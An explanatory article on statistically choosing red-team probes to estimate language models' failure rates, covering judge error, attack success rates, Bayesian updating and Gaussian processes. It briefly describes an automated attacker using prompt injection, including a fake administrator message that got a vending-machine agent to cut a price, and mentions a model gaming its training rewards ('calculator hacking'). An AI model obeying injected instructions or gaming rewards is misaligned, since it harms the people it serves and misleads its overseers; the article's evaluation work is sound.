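# Choosing red-team probes to learn the most about a model's failure rates

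## Red-team probes, prompt regions and failure rates

Red teaming is the practice of testing an artificial intelligence system with inputs that might draw out harmful, false or otherwise unwanted responses. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" team plays the enemy. Developers use red teaming to find faults before a release and, increasingly, to measure how safe a model is. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so both uses depend on which inputs the testers pick.

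A probe is one test prompt that a red team sends to the model, and the model's response either counts as a failure or doesn't. The prompt can be a single question or a whole task for an agent, a model that works through many steps with tools such as a web browser. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a program that searches for model errors automatically, uses a verifier to compare each response with a known correct answer. It records a 1 when the verifier rejects the response and a 0 when it accepts it. Safety questions rarely have a known correct answer, so a person or an automated judge has to decide whether each response is a failure.

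The judge is the person or model that makes this ruling. Some teams pay human raters, and others use a language model that reads each response against a written policy. A few failures are simple enough for an ordinary program to detect, such as a secret PIN appearing in the output. Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes do not cancel out. Suppose the true failure rate is p, the judge catches a fraction t of real failures, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of acceptable responses. The red team will then observe, on average, a rate of

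tp + f(1 − p).

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show that two models can each fail half the time and still have measured failure rates of 60% and 46%, even though the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's responses. The distortion is worse when failures are rare. If p is 0.1%, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses will report a failure rate of about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

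The policy used to make the ruling can also be unclear. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten prompts about political activities that an earlier benchmark had labeled harmful. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

### Automated red teaming and the budget

People did the first red teaming by hand, and the cost pushed developers to automate it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. It mainly uses prompt injection, which plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defending model and revises it based on the result, and only the final version counts. During training, the attacker was rewarded for each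 valid failure it caused, while the defending models were rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing their original task.

GPT-Red found more working attacks than human competitors had on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition. It also got an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, using a message that appeared to come from a trusted administrator. Wallace and colleagues say that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

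A model like this can write probes almost without limit, but running and judging them costs money. The red team's budget is the money available or the number of probes it buys. Agent tasks are especially expensive. Published prices come mostly from tests of ability, but a red team that attacks the same agents pays for the same long runs. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that running one agent through eight benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800 in fees. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single pass through one multimodal coding benchmark at more than $2,200 for the costliest model it lists, and developers repeat such passes whenever they change the prompt, the surrounding software or the model. Testing on a subset of tasks costs less, but the saving depends on which tasks are chosen. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a full pass through a benchmark of software repairs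 cost about $225, while running a fifth of the tasks cost between $41 and $80, depending on how they were chosen.

Human judges add to the cost of testing, since a rater can read only a few long agent transcripts in a day. There are also many models to test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a July release, covers three models and reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reported another round of tests on disallowed content.

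Because failures are rare, a limited budget of probes may not reveal any. If one response in 10,000 is a failure, a red team that samples ordinary use needs 10,000 probes on average to see the first.

### Regions, usage shares and target quantities

To allocate its probes sensibly, a red team has to divide the space of prompts into regions. A region, which statisticians call a stratum, is a group of prompts that the team treats together, such as a topic, a language or a cluster of similar requests. Each region has a usage share, the fraction of real use that falls in it, and a failure rate, the probability that the model fails on a prompt drawn from it. The failure rate is a probability because prompts within a region differ and because most models can answer the same prompt differently on different tries.

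Write wᵢ for the usage share of region i and pᵢ for its failure rate. If the regions do not overlap and together cover all use, the shares add up to 1, and the overall failure rate is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ,

where k is the number of regions. Take an invented assistant with three regions. Everyday English requests make up 90% of its use and fail 0.1% of the time, English medical questions make up 9% and fail 1% of the time, and requests in Swahili make up 1% and fail 20% of the time. The overall rate is 0.09% + 0.09% + 0.20%, or 0.38%. More than half of all failures come from one hundredth of the use.

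Narrower regions make specific failures easier to see but leave fewer probes for each region. If the team had put all medical questions in one region regardless of language, the trouble with Swahili would have been harder to see. But fifty languages crossed with forty topics make 2,000 regions, and a budget of 10,000 probes allows five for each.

The formula also requires usage shares, which developers can estimate from their own records but outsiders often cannot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI's traffic. When they used a public collection of chats instead, their predictions were weaker but still informative.

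A red team next has to choose its target quantity, the number the evaluation is meant to estimate. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators too often skip this step and report a benchmark score as if it were a direct measurement, when it is an inference about something they have not defined. A red team might reasonably want to estimate any of the following.

- The overall failure rate P, to forecast how many bad responses users will meet.
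- Each region's rate pᵢ, to decide where repairs should go.
- The worst region's rate, the largest of the pᵢ. Usage share plays no part in it, so a language with few speakers counts as much as English.
- The number of regions whose rate exceeds some threshold, for a release rule such as "no language above 2%".
- The share of use exposed to failures that nobody has found yet.

For the invented assistant, the overall failure rate is 0.38%, the highest rate in any region is 20%, and two regions exceed a threshold of 0.5%. If the red team has never tried Swahili prompts, and the failures in Swahili are unlike those in other regions, then 0.2% of all use ends in a kind of failure the team has never recorded.

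Real models show similar gaps between targets, such as the average failure rate and the worst case. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent 100 harmful prompts to GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, in effect treating each prompt as a separate region. The model refused most of the prompts more than 95% of the time. Yet the researchers estimated a 0.9 probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time, so a developer who looked only at the average could be wrongly reassured.

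Undiscovered failures are the hardest to probe for, because a team cannot write a test for a behavior it has not imagined. GPT-5.1, for example, had a new way of gaming its training rewards, which OpenAI later called "calculator hacking". Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated conversations would have exposed it before release. For a later model, they tested the prediction that any new misaligned behavior would appear in fewer than about 3 of every 100,000 cases.

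### Why attack success is not a failure rate

Red teams commonly report an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that the judge counts as successful. This rate describes only prompts that the red team chose because they might work, so it can differ from the model's failure rate on other prompts.

Suppose a red team hears that the invented assistant is weak in Swahili and uses 80 of its 100 probes there, with 10 in each of the other regions. It should expect about 16 failures, an attack success rate of 16%. That is about forty times the overall failure rate of 0.38%, even though every probe was fair and every judgment was correct. The team could correct for the uneven allocation by weighting each region's result by its usage share. This works only if the probes within each region are typical of it, but a skilled tester who writes ten medical prompts will write the ten most likely to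 make the assistant fail.

OpenAI's figures show how large the gap can be. On a set of deliberately hard prompts about sexual content, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its release, broke policy 5.2% of the time. From a sample of ordinary conversations, OpenAI forecast the same kind of violation in about 0.07% of real turns. The rate on hard prompts was more than seventy times the forecast rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports hard-prompt tests of a newer model, warns that its error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

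Automated search widens the gap because it uses earlier results to focus on where the model fails. Huang and colleagues' program tracks how often questions derived from each earlier question led to errors. It returns more often to those that led to more errors, while still giving some chance to those it has hardly tried. Its probes produced errors in Grok-4.1-fast between 35% and 47% of the time, depending on which benchmark supplied the first questions. Those rates depend on the search settings as well as on the model.

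Repetition inflates the figure in another way. If one try succeeds with probability p, and tries are independent, then at least one of K tries succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

A prompt that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues take the number 392 from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, in which one method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each prompt, and the second had one. Attack success rates therefore mean little without the number of attempts. The card for GPT-6 Astra includes this number. Over 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against that model and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 27.0% over 15 attempts would correspond to about 2% per attempt.

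Williams and colleagues tested whether attack success on hard prompts at least predicts the direction in which failure rates change in use. They compared successive OpenAI models on kinds of misbehavior whose real rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Results on hard prompts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 7 of 13 cases, barely better than chance. Results on a uniform sample of real conversations did so in 12 of 13. These are small numbers from one company, but they give little support to using hard prompts to infer trends in use.

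Attack success is still useful. A single success proves that a failure is possible, and for a severe harm that may be all a developer needs to know. Determined attackers also don't choose prompts in the proportions of ordinary use, so a team worried about them can define its target by stating what the attackers want, what they can do and how many tries they get.

### Updating an estimate with the Beta distribution

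When a red team draws its probes from a region without favoring likely failures, the results are direct evidence of that region's failure rate. A Bayesian analysis represents the team's beliefs about the rate as a probability distribution, called the prior before the results come in and the posterior afterwards.

The usual prior for a rate between 0 and 1 is the Beta distribution, with positive parameters a and b. Its density at p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and its mean is a/(a + b). If n independent probes produce r failures, the probability of that result is proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ. Multiplying the two expressions, as Bayes' rule requires, gives another Beta distribution as the posterior, with parameters a + r and b + n − r. Kher and colleagues use this update for the probability that a model behaves in a given way on a single prompt, and it works equally well for a region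 from which the team draws prompts at random.

Suppose a team starts with a Beta(1, 9) prior for the failure rate on medical questions, which has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The team sends 40 probes and sees 6 failures. The posterior is Beta(7, 43), with a mean of 7/50, or 14%, and a standard deviation of about 5 points. This estimate is closer to the observed 15% than to the prior's 10% because the prior carries only as much weight as a + b = 10 earlier probes. A more confident prior carries more weight. If the team starts with Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1%, the same results give an estimate of 5%, a third of the observed rate.

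The team can also use the update to calculate how one more probe would change an estimate. In the medical region, another failure would raise the estimate from 14% to 15.7%, and a non-failure would lower it to 13.7%. In an untouched region with the same Beta(1, 9) prior, a single failure would raise the estimate from 10% to 18.2%. Whether this larger change justifies moving to the untouched region depends on the team's target quantity, the usage shares and how much the team trusts the prior.

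Researchers have proposed three main ways to choose the next probe. Bayesian experimental design picks the probe with the largest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty that the team's statistical model predicts. Diversity-seeking search keeps an archive of the failures found so far and looks for new ones that differ from them, without estimating how common they are. Survey sampling draws probes at random with known probabilities, so the team can estimate failure rates without trusting a statistical model's predictions. It can also favor large and variable regions, as Neyman allocation does.

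## Choosing the next probe by expected information gain

In the Bayesian approach, a red team treats each probe as an experiment and calculates beforehand how much it expects to learn from the result. The statistician Dennis Lindley formalized this idea in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), which applied Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, devised for communication systems, to a scientist's beliefs about an unknown quantity. He had in mind experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, considered experiments done one after another, where the experimenter's uncertainty changes at each stage.

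Chaloner and Verdinelli (1995), in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat Lindley's measure as one case of a more general rule. The experimenter states how useful each possible outcome would be, then picks the design with the highest average usefulness, weighting each outcome by its probability under her current beliefs. Usefulness can be measured by information gain or by how small the error is in a particular estimate.

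Supporters of the approach point out that a red team usually has results for earlier models and some idea of which topics give trouble, and a prior lets it use that knowledge. They also argue that classical design methods are circular, because a formula that allocates probes by variability needs the failure rates that the team set out to measure. Individual results have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points in a region where the model fails 20% of the time, but 10 points where it fails 1% of the time. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection to classical design in general. A Bayesian team averages over its uncertainty about the rates instead of plugging in a guess.

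The team can also check its results after every probe and use them to choose the next one. Kher and colleagues note that the posterior remains valid when the team does this, whereas the usual confidence intervals assume that the number of probes was fixed in advance. These advantages depend on the team's statistical model, and a confident but wrong prior can steer probes away from the regions that most need testing.

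### The gain from one yes-or-no result

Shannon's measure, entropy, is larger when a probability distribution is more spread out. The information gain from a probe is the entropy of the team's beliefs before the result minus their entropy afterwards. The team cannot know this figure in advance, so it averages over the possible results, weighting each by how likely it thinks that result is. For a target quantity θ and a result y, the expected information gain is

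EIG = H(θ) − H(θ | y),

where H(θ) is the entropy of the team's present beliefs about θ, and H(θ | y) is the average entropy that will remain once it has seen y. Information theorists call this difference the mutual information between θ and y. It is symmetrical, so

EIG = H(y) − H(y | θ)

gives the same number. Rainforth and colleagues warn that expected information gain is often very expensive to compute. A probe is an easy case, because y has only two possible values.

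Suppose the target is a region's own failure rate p, and the team's current posterior is Beta(a, b). Write m = a/(a + b) for the posterior mean, which is also the probability that the next probe will show a failure. Let

h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x)

be the entropy of a yes-or-no result that has probability x. The uncertainty about the next result is then h(m). If the team knew p exactly, the remaining uncertainty would be h(p), so H(y | p) is the average of h(p) over the posterior.

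To find that average, multiply the Beta(a, b) density by p, which gives m times the Beta(a + 1, b) density. The average of ln p under Beta(a + 1, b) is ψ(a + 1) − ψ(a + b + 1), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The average of p ln p is therefore m[ψ(a + 1) − ψ(a + b + 1)]. The same argument works for 1 − p, and putting the pieces together gives

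EIG = h(m) − ψ(a + b + 1) + mψ(a + 1) + (1 − m)ψ(b + 1).

When a and b are whole numbers, the team can replace each ψ(n + 1) with the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, because the two differ by a constant that cancels. An unprobed region with the uniform prior Beta(1, 1) has m = 1/2, so its gain is 0.693 − 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.193 nats. A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

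Once a region has a fair number of results, the gain is close to 1/(2(a + b + 1)), which depends mainly on how many results the team already has there and very little on the failure rate. A team that wants to learn every region's own rate, and measures its progress in nats, will therefore spread its probes almost evenly across regions, whatever their failure rates or usage shares.

The team may learn almost nothing from a probe even when its result is very uncertain. If a region has produced 499 failures in 998 probes, the next probe has a 50% chance of producing a failure, the same as in an untouched region. But the expected gain is only about 0.0005 nats, because the team already knows the rate is close to one half.

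*Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, 2026) shows how much this can matter when language models play Twenty Questions. When the answer was a celebrity, GPT-4o won 86% of its games by asking the question with the largest expected information gain, and 64% by asking the question whose answer was hardest to predict. The models were trying to identify a hidden answer rather than measure a failure rate, but a red team that looked only for unpredictable results would make the same mistake.

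### Why the target quantity comes first

Suppose a red team divides an assistant's use into regions A, B and C and starts with a uniform Beta(1, 1) prior on each region's failure rate. It has seen one failure in 98 probes of A and three in 18 probes of B, and it has not yet probed C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage share | 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| Posterior | Beta(2, 98) | Beta(4, 16) | Beta(1, 1) |
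| Mean failure rate | 2% | 20% | 50% |
| Information gain about the region's own rate, in nats | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.193 |
| Expected fall in the variance of the overall rate, in millionths | 1.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |

If the team wants to know each region's own rate, it should probe C next. The expected information gain in C is eight times the gain in B and about forty times the gain in A. C's gain shrinks as results come in, from 0.193 to 0.137 nats after one probe, but C will still have the highest gain until it has had about as many probes as B.

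Now suppose the team wants the overall failure rate, P, and measures its uncertainty by the variance of its estimate. The variance of a Beta(a, b) distribution is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). One more probe will move the posterior mean to (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) if it shows a failure and to a/(a + b + 1) if it doesn't. These two values lie 1/(a + b + 1) apart, and the failure has probability m, so the variance of the updated mean is

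m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1)².

This is also the amount by which the probe should reduce the variance of the region's rate, on average, because the present variance equals the variance of the updated mean plus the average variance that remains. Each region's rate enters P multiplied by its usage share w. If the team's beliefs about the regions are independent, a probe should therefore reduce the variance of P by

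w²m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1)².

For region B this is 0.095² × 0.16/21², or about 3.3 millionths, which puts B first. Region C has dropped from first place to last. If the team keeps applying the rule and the posterior means don't change, B receives the first ten probes, A and B share the next 66, and C gets its first only after those 76.

C goes unprobed for so long because the overall rate, P, hardly depends on C's rate. The estimate of P has a variance of about 228 millionths, and C contributes only 2.1 millionths. Learning C's rate exactly would reduce the variance less than the next probe of B.

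The order changes because the target changed, not because variance replaced entropy. If the team uses variance to measure its uncertainty about each region's own rate, C still comes first, with an expected fall in variance of 0.028, compared with 0.00036 for B and 0.000002 for A. When the target is the overall rate, each region's variance is multiplied by the square of its usage share, so a region with half a percent of use counts for very little. Over many probes, the rule for the overall rate approaches Neyman allocation, which gives each region probes in proportion to its usage share times the standard deviation of its results.

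A red team therefore has to decide what it wants to estimate or predict before it can say which probe is the most informative. As Chaloner and Verdinelli wrote in 1995, "Much depends however on what is to be estimated". They add that the best design for estimating a quantity may be a poor one for predicting future results. In *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) distinguish Lindley's measure of what a sample reveals about an unknown parameter from a measure of what it reveals about later observations.

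Statisticians do not agree on what may count as a measure of an experiment's information, as Ginebra observed in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (2007). Machine-learning researchers usually compute mutual information with a model's parameters, but some have found this a poor guide for choosing test cases in an evaluation. Rainforth and colleagues stress that a team can define information gain for almost any quantity it can simulate, including predictions. The team has to choose the right quantity itself, and the calculation will not reveal a bad choice.

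### Counting prompts above a threshold

Kher and colleagues built a complete algorithm around a different target, the number of prompts in a fixed list whose success rate is above some threshold. They treat each prompt as its own region. If success means that the model refuses and the threshold is 95%, the target is the number of prompts with a failure rate below 5%.

The algorithm uses this count because its probability distribution has an exact formula. The count can also show differences that an average hides. On MT-Bench, a set of general requests, a judge preferred GPT-4o mini's answers to GPT-4.1 nano's about half the time overall, but it reliably preferred GPT-4o mini on 23 of the 80 prompts and GPT-4.1 nano on about 20 others. Testing each prompt only once is also misleading. On GAIA, a set of research questions that require web searches, GPT-5.4 nano answered 17 of 27 correctly in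 one run. After repeated runs, six was the most probable number of questions that it would answer correctly more than 90% of the time.

Let q be the team's current probability that a given prompt is above the threshold. If the prompts are independent, the variance of the number above the threshold is the sum of q(1 − q) over all prompts. A prompt that is almost certainly above or below the threshold adds almost nothing to this variance. The algorithm repeats four steps.

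1. For each prompt, compute q now, and compute what it would become after a success and after a failure.
2. Use a value for the prompt's success rate to average over those two results, and find how much q(1 − q) should fall. This expected fall is the reward for probing that prompt.
3. Send the prompt with the largest reward to the model and have the judge label the response.
4. Add 1 to the matching parameter of that prompt's Beta distribution.

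The second step needs a success rate, which is unknown. The greedy version of the algorithm uses the posterior mean. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, instead draws a value at random from each prompt's posterior. A prompt with few results has a wide posterior, so its draws vary widely and occasionally give it a high reward that the posterior mean would not. This randomness is meant to keep the search from settling too early on a few prompts.

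With the greedy choice, the reward simplifies. The present q is the average of its two possible later values, which can be called q₁ after a failure and q₀ after a non-failure, so the expected fall in variance is

m(1 − m)(q₁ − q₀)².

For this target, a probe is worth sending only if its result could change the team's mind about which side of the threshold the prompt is on.

The same reward ranks regions A, B and C in yet another order if the team wants to know how many of them have failure rates above 2%. The team is now 41% sure that A's rate is above 2%. A failure in A would raise that to 68%, and a non-failure would lower it to 40%. A comes first with a reward of 0.0015, followed by C with 0.0004. B's reward is practically zero because its failure rate is almost certainly above 2%. If the team raises the threshold to 10%, C comes first with a reward of 0.0081, and A's reward is almost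 zero.

### How many probes the algorithm saves

Kher and colleagues compared both versions with a round-robin, which goes through the prompts in order and gives each the same number of probes. They stored 100 responses per prompt for the two chat benchmarks and 20 for the two agent benchmarks, then replayed the evaluation 1,000 times with these responses. The saving is the share of the budget left over when greedy choice matches the round-robin's final accuracy. The round-robin reached that accuracy after 50 probes per prompt on the chat benchmarks and 15 on the agent benchmarks.

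| Benchmark | Prompts | What counts as success | Threshold | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 | The judge prefers GPT-4o mini's answer | 0.75 | 48% |
| ALFWorld | 15 | An agent completes a simulated household task | 0.9 | 47% |
| GAIA | 27 | An agent answers a research question correctly | 0.9 | 40% |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | GPT-4o mini refuses a harmful request | 0.95 | 0% |

On GAIA, a 40% reduction means about 243 agent runs instead of 405. Greedy choice did slightly better than Thompson sampling overall. At one budget on ALFWorld, the average error in the count was 0.13 for greedy choice, 0.25 for Thompson sampling and 0.38 for the round-robin. The researchers conclude that extra exploration may not help in this setting. One likely reason is that the reward already favors prompts whose status is uncertain, so random draws add little.

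The algorithm saved nothing on JailbreakBench, the only one of the four that resembles red teaming. Kher and colleagues explain that the adaptive versions use their probes to confirm that prompts meet such a high refusal threshold. Since GPT-4o mini refuses almost every prompt reliably enough to meet it, these versions end up sampling much the same prompts as the round-robin.

Starting from a uniform prior, a team needs 44 refusals in a row to be 90% sure that a prompt's refusal rate is above 0.95, but only 10 to be 90% sure that it is above 0.8. When Kher and colleagues lowered the refusal-rate threshold to 0.8 or below, most prompts quickly met it, and the remaining probes went to the few doubtful ones. Greedy choice then saved between 54% and 84% of the probes.

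Their simulations fit this explanation. Adaptive choice had no advantage when all 100 simulated prompts behaved alike, but it helped when the model always refused half of the prompts and refused the other half 75% of the time. This is a problem for red teams because a well-trained model refuses most harmful prompts almost every time, and developers of such models tend to set strict thresholds.

Greedy's reduction in error on the agent benchmarks also depends on the reference answer used to measure error. Kher and colleagues used the posterior that they would have reached with every stored response. After ten probes per prompt, round-robin's error against that posterior was 3.4 times greedy's on GAIA and 3.0 times on ALFWorld. When they instead used the number of prompts whose observed success rate was above the threshold, a simpler standard, the ratios fell to 1.11 and 1.02. They note that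 a count based on 20 responses per prompt is itself noisy. Still, the larger ratios describe how soon a team reaches the answer that exhaustive sampling would give, which can differ from the truth. On MT-Bench, which had more stored responses, the ratio was about 1.4 by either standard.

Adaptive choice can leave some prompts untried for a while. By the time the round-robin had tried every JailbreakBench prompt once, greedy choice had tried only 26% of them, and it needed four times as many probes to try them all. It also returned to two prompts so often that the researchers had to store 300 responses for each. On the other three benchmarks, greedy choice had tried every prompt within an average of two probes per prompt.

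If a team comparing two models allocates probes to each separately, the models will receive different mixes of prompts, and part of any measured difference may come from the mix. Kher and colleagues add the two models' rewards for each prompt and send the prompt with the highest total to both. They tested this on 50 simulated tasks with only 25 probes per model. The joint rule picked the better model in 84% of runs, against 73% for the round-robin. Choosing greedily for each model separately picked the better model in 92% of runs, but gave the two models the same mix in only 6%.

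All these results concern fixed lists of prompts, and they treat prompts as independent, so success on one never changes the estimate for another. Kher and colleagues mention that Gaussian processes could relax the independence assumption by letting results from similar prompts inform each other. They leave the model's behavior on prompts outside the list to later work.

### Repeating a prompt or trying a new one

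A red team that samples prompts from a region can either resend a prompt or draw a new one. The Beta update for a region assumes that each probe uses a new prompt, so ten tries at one prompt do not count as ten probes of the region.

Suppose the failure rates of individual prompts in the region have variance V, and the average variance of repeated results on a single prompt is U. If the team tries each of K prompts n times, the variance of its estimate of the region's average rate is

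V/K + U/(Kn).

With a budget of B = Kn probes, this equals (nV + U)/B, which is smallest when n is 1. A new prompt is therefore always better than a repeat for estimating the average rate, provided it uses no more of the budget.

Repeating prompts can make the estimated failure rate much less precise than using new ones. Suppose the failure rates of a region's prompts follow a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution, so that most prompts rarely fail, a few fail often, and the average rate is 9%. With 10,000 probes, the standard error of the estimated average is 0.29 percentage points if every prompt is new, 0.47 with ten tries per prompt, and 1.26 with a hundred. Ten tries at one prompt give slightly less information about the average than four new prompts. Repeats make more sense when new prompts are expensive. If writing a prompt costs twenty times as much as running it once, the best plan in this region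 is to try each prompt about nine times.

Some quantities can't be estimated without trying the same prompt more than once. If every prompt in a region fails 10% of the time, an attacker who gets ten tries at one randomly chosen prompt will succeed 65% of the time. If one prompt in ten always fails and the others never do, the same attacker will succeed only 10% of the time. A team that tries each prompt once can't tell these cases apart, because the average failure rate is 10% in both.

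In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a budget between harmful requests and tries per request to estimate how often an attacker succeeds within N tries. They assume that success probabilities vary between requests according to a Beta(α, β) distribution. The share of requests on which all N tries fail then falls roughly as N to the power −α, so estimating α well matters most. In a simulation with 10,000 probes and a true distribution of Beta(0.4, 4), the estimate of α varied least with about ten tries at each of 1,000 requests. About five tries per request worked best for estimating β.

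Tests with real attacks gave less clear results. They used up to 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. With about 800 probes, ten tries at each of 80 requests gave an average error of 2.98 percentage points, compared with 3.42 for five tries at all 159 and 3.46 for twenty tries at 40. With about 8,000 probes, the best and worst plans differed by only 0.12 points, so the choice of plan seems to matter most when there are few probes. Each figure relies on the assumed Beta distribution, which passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the twelve combinations of attacker, model and judge checked.

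Feng and colleagues also found that their predictions got worse when the number of tries varied across requests, even with the same average per request. They varied the numbers at random, so the result does not show that choosing them adaptively would have the same effect. But if a team lets the greedy algorithm concentrate on borderline prompts, the resulting data may be less useful for later estimating success within N tries.

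### Looking more than one probe ahead

Each of these rules scores the next probe as if it were the last. Rainforth and colleagues call this "subtly sub-optimal", because the current choice also affects how much the team can learn later. Over T probes, the total expected information gain is the sum of the expected gains at each step. A plan that maximizes the sum may begin with a probe that scores poorly by itself.

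In the simplest setting, where each result depends only on the failure rate the team wants to learn, choosing each probe without planning ahead probably loses little. A second probe of a region is never expected to give more information than the first, so a probe that looks nearly worthless won't be the first step of a much better plan.

Probe results often also depend on other factors, such as the judge's accuracy. Suppose a team has a new automated judge and thinks it equally likely that the labels are always right or always reversed. A probe of region C will be labeled a failure half the time, whatever C's true rate, so its expected information gain is zero. The team could instead check the judge on one response whose correct label it knows, but that reveals nothing about C, so its gain is also zero. Together, the two steps give the full 0.193 nats. A team that looks only one step ahead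 would choose neither as long as any other probe had a positive expected gain. Real judges are rarely this bad, but checking one still makes every later label more informative, even though the check itself reveals nothing about the failure rate.

Red teams often send probes in batches, before seeing any results. If a team scores each probe separately and sends the top twenty, all twenty may go to the same region, even though each one adds less information than the last. The team can avoid this by choosing probes one at a time and recalculating the scores after each choice, as if that probe had already run and left the posterior means unchanged. This is how the 76 probes above were split between A and B.

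Planning over a whole budget takes much more computation. Rainforth and colleagues describe deep adaptive design, in which experimenters simulate many complete experiments in advance and use them to train a neural network to choose each step from the results so far. During the real experiment, the network makes each choice almost instantly. They report that such networks have outperformed methods that optimize one step at a time in several studies, partly because the networks plan ahead and partly because they avoid errors from approximate updates. The simulations use the same prior and statistical model as the greedy rule, so if a red team trains the network on unrealistic failure rates, it will plan probes for a model unlike the one being tested.

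## Letting results in one region inform another

Under the rules described so far, a red team learns about a region only from the probes it sends there. But failures tend to cluster. For example, an assistant that gives bad medical advice in Swahili probably also gives bad legal advice in Swahili and bad medical advice in other languages with little training data.

The earlier example crossed fifty languages with forty topics to make 2,000 regions, with five probes in each. If all five probes in a region come back clean, then under a uniform prior there is still a 5% chance that the region's failure rate is above 39%. If the team knew that all forty topics in a language shared one failure rate, it could pool their probes, and 200 clean results would lower that 39% to 1.5%. Real topics have related but different failure rates, so the team needs to pool their results only partly.

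A surrogate model, which predicts how the tested model will do on untried prompts, can let results in one region inform predictions in another. Gaussian processes, which Kher and colleagues mentioned, are one kind of surrogate model.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Here the function f gives the failure rate f(x) of each prompt x. The team doesn't know f, so it assumes that the rates of any finite set of prompts jointly follow a normal distribution. The team specifies this distribution with a mean function m(x), its initial guess for the rate of prompt x, and a kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the rates of prompts x and x′. The kernel determines how much a result on one prompt changes the team's estimate for another.

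A common way to build a kernel for text is to turn each prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If d is the distance between two embeddings, one simple kernel is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−d/ℓ),

where s is the standard deviation of a single prompt's rate and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance.

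Suppose the team expects two similar prompts to fail 20% of the time each, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and puts the correlation between their rates at ρ = 0.8. The variance v of each rate is then 0.04. One yes-or-no result is a noisy measurement of a rate, and under these beliefs the noise has an average variance σ² of 0.12. If the team probes the first prompt and records y, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, its new estimate for the second prompt is

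0.2 + ρ(y − 0.2)v/(v + σ²),

and the variance of that estimate is

v − ρ²v²/(v + σ²).

A failure on the first prompt therefore raises its estimated failure rate from 20% to 40%, and raises the estimate for the second prompt, which nobody has tried, from 20% to 36%. A non-failure lowers the estimates to 15% and 16%. Either way, the standard deviation falls from 20 points to 17.3 for the first prompt and 18.3 for the second. Repeating the first prompt any number of times would not bring the second prompt's standard deviation below 12 points, because the two rates are not perfectly correlated.

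The benefit fades quickly with distance, since the reduction in variance depends on the square of the correlation. With the kernel above, two prompts one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.37, so probing one removes only 14% as much variance from the other as from the one probed.

For many probes, let X be the list of prompts already tried, y the list of results, K the table of kernel values between every pair of prompts in X, and I the identity matrix. The updated mean and variance for any prompt x are

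μ(x) = m(x) + k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m(X)),

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(X, x).

The matrix inverse keeps the team from counting the same evidence twice when several probes resemble one another. Inverting the matrix directly takes time that grows with the cube of the number of probes, so doubling the probes makes the calculation take about eight times as long.

### Rare failures in engineering

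Engineers used Gaussian processes to estimate failure probabilities well before anyone applied them to language models. *Sequential design of computer experiments* (Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues, 2010) considers a product that fails when a simulated quantity exceeds a safe limit. The operating conditions vary at random, and the goal is to estimate the probability α of failure. With plain random sampling, keeping the standard error to a fraction δ of α takes about 1/(δ²α) simulations. If α is 0.2% and δ is 10%, that means 50,000 simulations, or about 35 days at one minute each.

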